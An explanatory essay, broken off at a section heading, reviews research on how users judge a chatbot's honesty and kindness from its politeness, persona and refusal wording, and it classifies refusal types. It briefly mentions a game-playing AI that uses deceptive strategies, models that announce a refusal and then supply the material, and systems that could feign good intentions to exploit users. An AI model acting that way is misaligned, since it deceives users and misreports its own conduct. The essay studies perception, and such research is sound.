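# How ordinary users infer moral character from an AI's politeness and refusal style

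## What does it mean to see moral character in an AI?

Chatbot users make a character inference when they judge an AI system's moral qualities from how it talks, for example by deciding that it is honest, caring or principled. People judge strangers this way all the time, on evidence as thin as a tone of voice, a thank-you or the way someone says no. Chatbots supply plenty of that evidence because they apologise, sympathise and turn down requests in fluent prose.

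Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a reference letter from an employer the user never worked for. One system replies, "No. I can't write that." Another replies, "I'm sorry, I know job hunting is stressful, but I'm afraid I can't write that one for you." Both refuse without giving a reason, but a user could judge them quite differently. The curt reply may seem cold, or like the output of a crude keyword filter, though a charitable reader might find it plainspoken. The courteous reply seems considerate, and the user could easily go on to infer that the system is principled, that it objects to forged letters and cares about the user. Neither reply shows whether the system would write the same letter for someone who rephrased the request, and a user would need to know that before calling it principled.

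### Trust and the beliefs beneath it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper, offers the definition of trust that best suits this subject: "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can check up on them. Trust is therefore a state of the user, and it may or may not be deserved. Reliance is acting on what the system says, such as pasting a chatbot's code into a live website or taking the dose it gave. People can say they trust a system yet check every line it writes, or use its answer despite distrusting it because they are short of time.

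Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability, using the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict that this boss will punish whoever brings bad news, so they don't bring it.

Reliability, by contrast, is how often the system is accurate and does what it says, whatever users believe. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with reliability. If a chatbot gets nine in ten questions about spreadsheet formulas right and six in ten about tenancy law, a user with calibrated trust relies on it for the formulas and looks up the law. Manners are not part of either definition, but they matter because users can seldom measure reliability themselves and have to estimate it from whatever they can see.

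Mayer and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier accounts of what people believe about someone they trust. Some accounts listed as many as ten qualities, but three recurred: ability, benevolence and integrity. Applied to AI, these become three beliefs a user may hold. Perceived competence is the belief that the system can do the task well, and it is specific to a domain, as with the formulas and the tenancy law. Perceived benevolence is the belief that the system means well toward the user. Perceived integrity is the belief that it is honest and keeps to principles the user finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since few would credit a person who always pursues profit at any cost with integrity. Mayer and colleagues listed consistent past conduct, credible reports from other people, a sense of justice, and deeds that match words as influences on this judgment, but they did not include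 courtesy.

The three beliefs can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues illustrated this with a junior employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague known to be honest may lack the knowledge to help. Another may be honest and knowledgeable but have no attachment to the junior, so it would be unwise for the junior to confess mistakes to them. A third may mean well but be so inept that their help damages the junior's career. Similarly, a user may see a chatbot as kind but very bad at arithmetic, or as brilliant but indifferent.

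The model does not fit AI perfectly. Mayer and colleagues wrote it for two people in an organisation, and they limited their definition of trust to cases where the truster sees the other party as acting "with volition". Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a mere tool can depend on it without trusting it in this sense. They also defined benevolence as goodwill apart from any profit motive, which is odd to look for in a company's product. They expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have heard reports of each other but have little experience of how the other will treat them, and benevolence to matter more later. With a chatbot, the order may well be reversed. Its first reply can seem full of goodwill, but users need weeks to see whether it does what it says, and they may not keep track.

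Social psychologists usually work with two dimensions where Mayer and colleagues have three. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes warmth as a judgement of whether someone intends to help or harm, and competence as a judgement of whether they are able to. People judge warmth first, and it has the larger effect on how they feel and behave. The competence dimension corresponds closely to perceived competence in the three-part model. Warmth, however, combines benevolence and integrity, because researchers treat it as moral character in general and measure it with words such as kind, friendly and trustworthy.

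Merging kindness and honesty into a single judgment of warmth loses a distinction that matters here, because the two can conflict in everyday politeness. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of telling a friend that a bad poem "wasn't terrible". The speaker is being warm but not entirely frank. A user who rates a chatbot as warm may mean that it is kind or that it is honest, or may never have distinguished the two.

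### Social rules applied to a machine

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments and argued that people apply some of this to software too. Participants applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. Nass and Moon said people did this "mindlessly", meaning that they followed a social habit without believing that the machine warranted it. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes, the effects appeared even among participants who denied that computers deserved social treatment.

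In the founding experiment, from 1994, a desktop computer presented students with facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own performance as a tutor. Ten students rated the tutor on the same machine, and ten others rated it on an identical machine in another room. People tend to be generous when someone asks them in person, "How did I do?", and the students were generous to the computer too. The group using the same machine gave the tutor 5.6 on an index out of ten, while the group using the other machine gave it 4.5.

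Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, 5.7 against 5.7. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people today assume two computers share data, so participants may have been polite to both. The original groups were small, so chance may also have contributed to the first result.

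The failed replication does not settle the matter for chatbots. Heyselaar, like the original experimenters, made sure the computer never called itself "I" or used language suggesting a self or emotions, whereas chatbots do both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still hold for chatbots because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could, but it does not test this. Research on robots suggests otherwise. In *One size fits all?*, participants were less considerate toward robots than people are toward other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. People can still respond socially to something they know is a machine, but how strongly they do so seems to depend on the machine and on how used to it they are. The 1994 experiment and its replication also measured how politely people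 evaluate a computer, not whether they believe it is honest.

### Face, and why a polite no feels different

The standard account of politeness is Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which is based on Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English. Its central idea is face, the self-image and freedom from imposition that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Brown and Levinson held that people in every culture attend to both, but other scholars dispute this.

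Each kind of face has its own kind of politeness, which Zhao and Hawkins illustrate with comments on someone's work. Positive politeness builds rapport by approving of the listener, as in "I love your creativity here." Negative politeness hedges to impose as little as possible, as in "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal."

A refusal threatens the user's face in two ways. It blocks something the user wanted to do, and in the case of the reference letter it also hints that the user is the kind of person who forges letters. "I'm afraid I can't" softens the refusal, and "I know job hunting is stressful" restores some respect for the user. Both phrases address how users feel about themselves. Brown and Levinson's theory explains what courtesy does for the listener, but it doesn't support the inference listeners make from courtesy to truthfulness.

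### How much morality people see in AI systems

To see a machine as having an honest or dishonest character, people must see it as able to do right or wrong. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people in the United States attribute this capacity, called moral agency, to 14 AI systems and 12 other entities ranging from a rock to an adult human. Each of the 975 participants saw 13 of the 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. They rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for causing a bad outcome.

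A dinner plate scored 9 and an adult human 94. Among the AI systems, the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, at 23, and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from a cat's. All the AI systems scored well below a corporation.

Participants credited the same systems with hardly any capacity to feel, and rated ChatGPT no higher than a rock on pleasure and pain. Yet they held these systems accountable to a degree they would not hold a rock. Perceived ability to plan and perceived ability to feel were both associated with higher moral agency, but together they explained only 11% of the variation in the ratings of AI systems. For example, participants were told that Cicero, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, can use deceptive strategies. They rated it the best planner of all the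 AI systems, but in moral agency it ranked above only the Roomba and a chess program.

Wysa, a mental health chatbot, and Replika, a companion chatbot, scored above ChatGPT for moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people had in mind the psychological harm such products could do. That explanation fits the study's two questions, both of which concern harm and blame, better than the idea that a caring manner made the chatbots seem more moral. Neither question is about whether the entity is good, so a user could give a chatbot a high score and still think it a liar.

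The participants also gave their ratings after reading a description rather than after having a conversation. Ladak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw more mind in ChatGPT after reading only three prompts and its answers. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a month may well see more mind in it than the participants who gave these ratings.

### When manners are evidence of character

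It is reasonable to draw conclusions about people from their manners. Khadpe and colleagues contrast a coworker who thanks the cleaning staff every day unprompted with a manager who does so only when HR sends a reminder. Thanking people unprompted takes attention and some effort, and an inconsiderate person will often not bother. Unprompted thanks are therefore a diagnostic cue, a sign that appears more often when a quality is present than when it is absent. The greater that difference in frequency, the more the cue should change someone's opinion. If considerate and inconsiderate people said thank you equally often, hearing it would not help anyone tell them apart.

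Courtesy in a chatbot takes no such effort. Developers train it into their models, and a model that misleads its users can be as gracious as one that does not. Zhao and Hawkins's experiments show how freely the manner can vary. They had three models from 2024 write feedback on someone's performance, with instructions to be informative, to be kind, or to be both. Human judges could then pick out the reply written for the stated goal in about 75% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. The same model produced the blunt version and the gentle one, and all that had changed was the instruction. (The judges also preferred the models' replies to those of human writers in 66% of trials. That measures preference, and the experiment did not ask about trust or honesty.)

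An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Say a user starts out 70% sure that a system is honest. Say also that 95% of honest systems are polite, and 90% of dishonest ones. The system turns out to be polite. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the chance of meeting an honest and polite system by the chance of meeting a polite system of either kind:

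(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.665 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 0.71

The user should now be about 71% sure, one point more than before.

Now suppose the user applies a rule learned from people, among whom the honest are three times as likely to be polite as the dishonest (another invented number). A belief of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying by the ratio of 3 to 1 gives 21 to 3, or 7 to 1, which is a probability of 87.5%. The user is now far more confident than the same polite reply warrants. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the only mistake is using a ratio learned from people.

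Under the same invented figures, a curt reply is more informative than a polite one because curt replies are rare. Only 5% of honest systems are curt, against 10% of dishonest ones, so a curt reply should halve the odds that a system is honest and lower the user's estimate from 70% to about 54%. This assumes that curtness really is more common among dishonest systems. If it only reflects one company's house style, it isn't evidence of dishonesty.

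Two experiments by Khadpe and colleagues provide good evidence that people discount courtesy from another human once they learn that it came easily. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent either an apology or a message blaming the participant. ChatGPT had written all the messages. Half the participants saw a note at the end disclosing that John had written parts of the message with the help of AI, and the other half saw the same text without the note.

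In the first experiment, with 119 people, the researchers asked how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. They divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help distinguish warm people from cold ones, and scores closer to 1 are stronger evidence of warmth. The apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with it. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, which is only roughly right, a warm person would be three times as likely as a cold one to write the unlabeled apology, but no more likely to write the labeled one. The label also raised the blaming message's score from 0.39 to 0.50, although that change was not statistically significant.

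The second experiment, with 280 people, added messages of thanks and bragging after a successful event. Participants directly rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apology are large and statistically clear, while the small rises for brag and blame could be due to chance. If participants simply disapproved of people who use AI to write to their friends, we would expect John to lose warmth in every row. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, whether it makes him look good or bad. Participants' explanations fit this conclusion. When asked why John had used AI, they most often said that he needed help finding the words, and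 only 9 of the 145 reasons the researchers counted concerned his character.

In these experiments, though, readers were judging John, who is human. They discounted his apology because a machine had helped with it. By the same logic, they should discount an apology written entirely by a machine, but the experiments did not test that, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that users judge polite systems more trustworthy even though the politeness has no social function. If so, people discount a friend's apology when a machine helped with it, but don't apply the same discount to a machine's own politeness.

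### What the rating scales pick up

Testing that suspicion requires measuring what users believe about a system's honesty, and the usual questionnaires are poor at isolating that belief. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on refusals with 599 participants, used 13 items meant to cover warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and the intention to use the system again. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, placed all 13 items in a single group. Their loadings (the strength of each item's tie to the group) were between .66 and .90. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the items are with one another, was .96 out of a possible 1. Participants who found the system likable also tended to find it intelligent, efficient and believable.

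Nahar and colleagues averaged the items into a single overall evaluation, which is a sensible way to treat such data, but the average can't be used to measure perceived integrity. None of the items used the words "honest" or "principled", and ratings on the nearest ones, "trustworthy", "believable" and "reliable", rose and fell with the rest. The 1994 politeness experiment had the same problem. The researchers combined 21 adjectives, including "accurate" and "fair" as well as "fun" and "warm", into one score of how positively people felt toward the computer.

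A single factor can have more than one cause. Users who enjoy talking to the system may rate it highly on everything because they like it. Or participants may be able to tell warmth from competence, but the experiment never showed them a system that had one without the other, such as a rude system that was always right.

The experiments with John support the second possibility, at least for judgments of people. The AI label lowered his perceived competence from 4.70 to 4.09 overall, and this effect did not differ significantly between kinds of message. Its effect on his perceived warmth, however, depended heavily on whether he was apologising or blaming. If both scales had measured only liking, the label would not have affected them so differently. Even so, the warmth scale averaged eight items, including "likeable", "kind" and "trustworthy", so an apology that made John more likeable would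 have raised his score whether or not anyone thought him more honest.

To learn about perceived integrity, researchers have to ask about it separately. They could ask, for instance, whether the system would admit a mistake the user had not noticed, or whether it would keep to the same rule if another user pressed harder. They also need to report these answers separately before averaging them with anything else. If a study finds that a gentler tone raised "trust", but the trust score is an average of ratings on thirteen positive adjectives, readers cannot tell from the average whether participants thought the system was more honest or just liked it better.

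## Does a warm tone or a human persona make an AI seem honest, or only kind?

People generally rate a warm or polite chatbot as kinder than a cold or blunt one. It is less clear whether they also think it more honest, because few researchers have asked about honesty separately. Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks (2025) did so in *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*. They had 284 university students read a dialogue in which either a chatbot or a human teacher gave a student feedback, worded either politely or directly. The participants then rated the chatbot or teacher on expertise, benevolence and integrity, the three beliefs about trustworthiness. They also rated communion (roughly, friendliness) and agency (drive and assertiveness, not moral responsibility).

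Politeness raised perceived benevolence and communion, while directness raised perceived agency. The abstract mentions no effect on integrity. Brummernhenrich and colleagues had predicted that politeness would make chatbots seem more trustworthy, so they would probably have mentioned a rise in integrity if they had found one, but the omission doesn't prove there was no effect. The students also saw the chatbot as less benevolent than the teacher.

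For *When the bot walks the talk*, Lalot and Bertram (2024) of the University of Basel ran two pilot studies with 313 people and then a main study with 1,001. Participants read sample conversations with Conversea, a chatbot invented for the research, and then imagined using it themselves. A personalised version called the user by name and referred to earlier conversations, and the other version did neither. Participants judged the personalised chatbot more able and more benevolent. Kern (2025) reports in *Conversing with chatbots*, the university's account of the research, that they did not credit it with significantly more integrity. They also did not trust it significantly more. With a thousand participants, the study would probably have detected a large effect on integrity, but it could have missed a small one.

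It makes sense that personalisation would work this way. A chatbot that remembers a user's sick dog looks attentive and shows that it can keep track of a conversation, but this doesn't show that it would admit a mistake.

Integrity nevertheless predicted trust better than benevolence did. Participants who thought Conversea was able and honest tended to trust it, and thinking it benevolent as well added little. This is a correlation, because Lalot and Bertram varied personalisation, not honesty. People who already trusted the chatbot may have rated its integrity higher for that reason. Participants were also keener to use the personalised version because it seemed more human, not because they trusted it more. A persona can therefore attract users without convincing them that the system is honest.

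Friendliness occasionally makes a system seem less honest. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, cite earlier research in which people found a polite robot exercise coach friendly but sometimes disingenuous. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check a chatbot's answers, only seven participants mentioned its warmth in their comments. Three said it helped, and four held it against the chatbot. One of the four complained that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

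Cox and colleagues gave 158 people a plan, such as eating a burger or watering the garden with a hosepipe, and had a chatbot advise against it. The chatbot told some participants directly what they should not do and politely suggested an alternative to others. For a third group, it appeared to let its disapproval slip, with an "um" or an "uh", before correcting itself. The researchers intended the slips to make the chatbot seem spontaneous and authentic. The polite version provoked the least reactance, the annoyance people feel when someone threatens their freedom to choose, and was generally the most persuasive, but participants found it dull. They found the version with slips funnier and more human than the polite one, but also more irritating. Cox and colleagues measured reactance and intentions, not perceived integrity, so their results don't show whether the slips made the chatbot seem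 more sincere.

### Ratings of a chatbot as "moral"

One experiment suggests that a persona can affect moral judgments too. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to GPT-4o in their own languages for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers independently varied how human-like and how sociable the chatbot was. The human-like version had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji, informal language and replies that arrived at uneven speeds, while the machine-like version had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. The sociable version was warm and empathetic and asked follow-up questions, while the less sociable one kept to facts and the task.

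Participants rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales, including one for "moral". The version that was both human-like and sociable scored 0.39 points higher for seeming human than the version that was neither. Seven of the ten ratings rose, including "moral", but intelligence, competence and consciousness did not.

What this means for honesty depends on how people understood "moral". Schimmelpfennig and colleagues grouped it with "conscious" and "soul" as traits of a sentient being, so a higher rating might reflect perceived moral agency rather than goodness. People also rarely mentioned morality unprompted. In a separate study of 1,100 people in ten countries, the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Conversation flow came up in 32% of answers, authenticity in 18%, and morality in fewer than 0.5%.

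The 2,400 participants did not act as if they trusted the human-like chatbot more, either. In a game with real incentives, they could entrust it with 0 to 100 points. The most and least human-like versions received almost exactly the same amount on average, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference as large as a fifth of a standard deviation.

Seeming intelligent may improve an AI's moral reputation more than seeming human does. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, on whether people infer morality from intelligence. The inference is unreliable, because a capable system can pursue bad ends as well as good ones. Yet in one of its comparisons, participants in the high-intelligence condition expected the AI to be more moral. A crisp, expert tone might therefore raise perceived integrity indirectly, by making the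 system seem more capable. The Conversea result shows that this isn't automatic, since personalisation raised perceived ability there without significantly raising perceived integrity.

### Does warmth raise trust?

Far more experiments measure trust than integrity, and their questionnaires often mix the two. *Vibe Check* (2025), an experiment on chatbot personality, includes "The chatbot has integrity" in its trust scale, alongside statements about whether the chatbot is dependable and reliable.

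Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* that warmth raised trust. They instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and likewise for competence. Each of 58 participants chatted with all nine combinations about an assigned subject (biology, American history, healthy living or relationships) and rated them on seven-point scales. Trust rose by 2.3 points from minimal to maximal competence but by only 0.6 from minimal to maximal warmth, although the added warmth made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human.

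Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came between the minimal and medium settings, and going from medium to maximal made no detectable difference. Participants may have been penalising a cold chatbot more than rewarding a warm one. They also encountered every version in turn, which would have made the cold ones stand out.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), which compared eight personality styles in chatbots that discussed a charitable cause, contains a similar hint. Ratings of benevolence and competence differed between the styles, but the difference in overall trust just missed statistical significance. When the researchers compared attitudes separately, pessimistic chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on trust than optimistic ones. As with warmth, this could be because pessimism lowers trust rather than because optimism raises it.

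Kadambi and colleagues had another 57 participants talk to chatbots that varied in empathy. Cognitive empathy, working out what the user is feeling, raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy, appearing to share the feeling, had no detectable effect on trust, though it made the chatbot seem more human.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found in *Personalized to Persuade* that adding warmth to a neutral assistant did not detectably change trust. Their 407 participants, recruited in the United Kingdom, read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services, and each participant approved or rejected that budget. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prepared arguments with everyone.

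For some participants the assistant added praise and emojis. It also explained its points to some of them through their job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualisation. Everyone then made the decision again. Participants noticed both changes, but neither detectably affected their trust. Yazan and colleagues measured emotional trust and trust in the assistant's competence, and neither scale measures integrity separately. They suggest that the neutral assistant may already have been warm enough, since participants rated its warmth 4.49 out of 7. That would fit Kadambi and colleagues' results, in which warmth stopped mattering above the medium setting.

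Participants relied heavily on the assistant regardless of its tone. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% switched to rejecting it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. There was no correct answer, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, but it shows that an assistant can have a lot of influence without being charming.

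The assistant's style did affect how much confidence people kept in the experts, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The plain assistant reduced that confidence most. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, and so did contextualisation alone. When combined, the two effects largely cancelled out, and the assistant that used both was not significantly less persuasive than the plain one. People may have seen praise or tailoring as a sales technique, which would be a judgment about the assistant's motives, but Yazan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The separate effects of warmth and contextualisation were also no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers.

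*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes trust, trusting behaviour and the judgment that something is trustworthy. In the flood experiment, style changed participants' confidence in the experts but did not detectably change their own trust in the assistant or their decisions. Trust in the assistant's competence predicted which participants switched, but emotional trust did not. However, participants reported their trust after deciding, so some may have raised their opinion of the assistant to justify having followed it.

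### Names, wording and voice

A warm, human persona can make people feel closer to a chatbot without making them trust it more. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 868 people in Germany chat about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a chip icon and gave concise, factual answers. Kai scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale of parasocial interaction, the one-sided sense of a relationship that people can feel with a television presenter. Kai's trust score was 0.15 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

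In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Different versions described the chatbot in human terms such as warmth and empathy, in machine terms such as precision and objectivity, or in neither. Each version also emphasised either the risks of AI or the progress it brings. Among people who read about the risks, machine terms raised trust by 0.48 of a point compared with an article that used neither. Human terms raised it by 0.28, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Among people who read about progress, machine terms did not raise trust. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the wording reassured readers who had been worried by the article.

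They conclude that people apply different standards to a chatbot they read about and one they talk to. In the article, precision made the chatbot seem more reliable, while in conversation the sense of a responsive partner mattered more. That account plausibly fits the results as a whole, but the trust scores differ less between the two experiments than it suggests. Among readers of the risk article, the machine description scored 0.20 of a point higher than the human one (0.48 minus 0.28), and in the live chat InfoBot scored 0.15 higher than Kai. Both gaps are small and in the same direction. The article experiment showed a larger effect partly because it included a group that saw neither description. The experiments also used different subjects and different cues, so they can't isolate the effect of reading versus chatting.

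Comparisons across the other studies also suggest that format matters little. Students who read polite feedback and readers of Conversea's personalised chats both saw more benevolence, and people who talked live to the warm flood assistant rated it warmer than the neutral one. However, the written studies can't reproduce the experience of being praised or corrected by the chatbot.

Evidence on first-person speech is thinner. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", lowered people's intention to trust the system and their agreement with its answers. The expressed doubt alone might explain the drop, regardless of the "I". An experiment on the pronoun itself would need to keep the degree of doubt the same, for instance by comparing "I'm not sure" with "This is uncertain".

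Spoken replies may make an AI seem more like a person. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) summarises research in which people perceived more personhood in synthetic speech than in text, even when they knew the speech was artificial. It also cites a study in which spoken replies were more persuasive than equivalent text. But making the voice sound more human may add little. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people in an experiment on AI-assisted self-diagnosis heard either a human-like or a machine-like voice, and rated the two differently on seven of eight qualities. The AI had a large effect on how people's confidence changed, about one point on the scale, but that effect differed by only 0.05 of a point between the voices. The voice made no significant difference to how far people changed their diagnosis either. Both results measure influence and don't show which voice people thought more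 honest.

### Telling people what an AI wants

In the experiments so far, statements about an AI's aims have had a much bigger effect than a warm tone. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, had 400 US residents play a trust game. Each player starts with ten tokens and decides how many to send to a partner. The experimenter triples the tokens sent, and the partner decides how many to give back, so sending tokens is profitable only if the partner is generous.

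Before playing, participants read a short description of the other player, who was a human or an AI agent. The description called the other player either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them", and gave the player's skill at the game as 1 or 10 out of 10.

| Other player | Tokens sent to a "partner" | Tokens sent to an "opponent" |
|---|---|---|
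| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 |
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 |

The AI received as many tokens as a human when its intentions were good, but far fewer when they were selfish. High skill raised the amount by only about 0.7 of a token on average, for humans and AI agents combined. Samson and Zaleskiewicz link the penalty for a selfish AI to people's fear of machines that pursue their own goals.

The researchers varied what they call warmth by telling participants the other player's aims, which has little to do with tone. It is sensible to send more money to someone who reportedly wants to help. When a chatbot itself says "I want what's best for you", users have much less reason to believe it, since a system designed to exploit them could say the same. The experiment therefore shows how much people care about an AI's intentions, not how readily they accept its own account of them. It also didn't separate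 kindness from honesty, because ratings of the other player as "friendly" and "trustworthy" were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them.

### When tone has to suit the stakes

A chatbot's advice can also reveal its values, and people may judge its tone in light of that advice. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested this with 447 people from a Chinese online panel, most of them young, urban and well educated. As Dolan (2026) describes in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants first spent about six minutes discussing stress with a chatbot. The chatbot was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. Participants then read a moral dilemma in which people might be harmed or die, and the chatbot recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause any harm.

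Participants rated the chatbot's moral agency, its moral emotion (its capacity to feel or show concern) and its trustworthiness. The trustworthiness ratings covered competence, benevolence and integrity.

Tone alone had little effect on perceived agency or emotion. In the milder dilemma, people tended to see the warm chatbot as more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they attributed more agency and emotion to the formal chatbot, especially when it recommended the trade-off. Overall, chatbots that accepted the trade-off also seemed slightly more capable of moral emotion than those that refused. Zhang suggests that participants saw acceptance as concern for the people who would be saved rather than as cold calculation.

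Dolan reports the result for trustworthiness as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the warm chatbot seemed more honest in the milder dilemma or only better-intentioned. The dilemmas were also fictional and the participants had nothing to lose, so someone deciding about their own surgery might react differently.

The idea that warmth suits low stakes explains only some of the conflicting results on trust. It fits the finding that the neutral assistant was the most persuasive about the flood budget, a fairly serious public decision. But warmth should then have raised trust most in the conversations about food, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no overall increase there. Kadambi and colleagues report that personal topics such as relationships amplified some effects, but topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no two topics differed significantly after correction for multiple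 comparisons.

### Culture and length of use

The flat average in the six-country experiment may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like versions of the chatbot raised self-reported trust and made people more likely to see it as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a human name and informal style but without the added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with human-like machines may make people in Japan quicker to notice inauthenticity. If so, the persona made the chatbot seem less sincere, but the researchers did not ask participants about sincerity.

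These country results are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 estimates. Even if human-like design had no effect anywhere, about five of those would be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance. Brazil and Japan are good places to repeat the experiment, but the results so far don't establish that each country has a characteristic response to AI.

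Longer acquaintance might also change people's judgments. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 people at a university in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend over five days and wrote a journal over another five, with about half journaling first. They rated AI as more empathetic and more lifelike after talking to ChatGPT than after journaling, but they did not trust it more.

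Five days is longer than a single laboratory chat but short compared with months of daily use, and a sample of 52 is too small to rule out a modest change in trust. The trust questionnaire also covered whether people could count on the AI to be correct, which is about competence, not honesty.

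## How do current models word their refusals, and who decides the wording?

Many chatbot refusals give a reason, which users can interpret along with the tone. "My guidelines don't allow it" comes across differently from "that would be wrong", even if both replies withhold the same thing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,200 replies from 16 language models by differences like these, drawing on research into how people refuse one another.

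### Three layers of a refusal

The first layer of their taxonomy records whether the model complies fully, complies partially by delivering a recognisable part of what the user asked for, or does not comply. The researchers ignored any statement in the reply about whether the model was complying, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide the material, or agree to provide it and then don't.

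The second layer is the reason. The invented replies below show how each type might look if a user asked for the forged reference letter from the first section.

| Type of refusal | Example | Where it places the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." | Nowhere, so the user has to guess |
| Capacity-based | "I have no record of your work history, so I can't write a reference." | On the system's limits |
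| Policy-based | "My guidelines don't allow me to write references for jobs you never had." | On the system's rules |
| Ethics-based | "I can't write this, because it would deceive the person hiring." | On the request, and so partly on the user |

Li and colleagues distinguish policy-based refusals from ethics-based ones because the first present the limit as imposed from outside, while the second present the moral judgment as the model's own. The categories overlap, since developers often write their policies for ethical reasons. The same safety training could produce either wording, so the stated reason is weak evidence of why the model refused.

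Real replies often mix reasons. The researchers classified those replies by the reason closest to the words of refusal. They ignored stock phrases such as "As an AI", so "As an AI, I can't fulfil this request" counts as a bare refusal.

The third layer is phrasing. An explicit refusal contains words like "I can't" or "I won't", while an implicit one, such as "I don't feel comfortable with this", leaves the user to infer the refusal. Eleven other features can accompany either kind. Some of them soften the refusal, including apologies, expressions of sympathy and hedges ("I may not be able to do that"). Others express a judgment of the request. "Faking a reference is dishonest" is a negative stance, and "It would be better to ask a former teacher" is a normative suggestion, because it presents another course of action as more proper.

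A model can also offer a substitute ("Would you like help with a cover letter?") or write the cover letter without asking. Li and colleagues call the second an executed alternative, so their definition of partial compliance is fairly narrow. If a model answers a dangerous question with safe general information, they count the reply as partial compliance only when that information is part of what the user requested. Otherwise, they classify it as a refusal with an executed alternative.

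### What the models wrote

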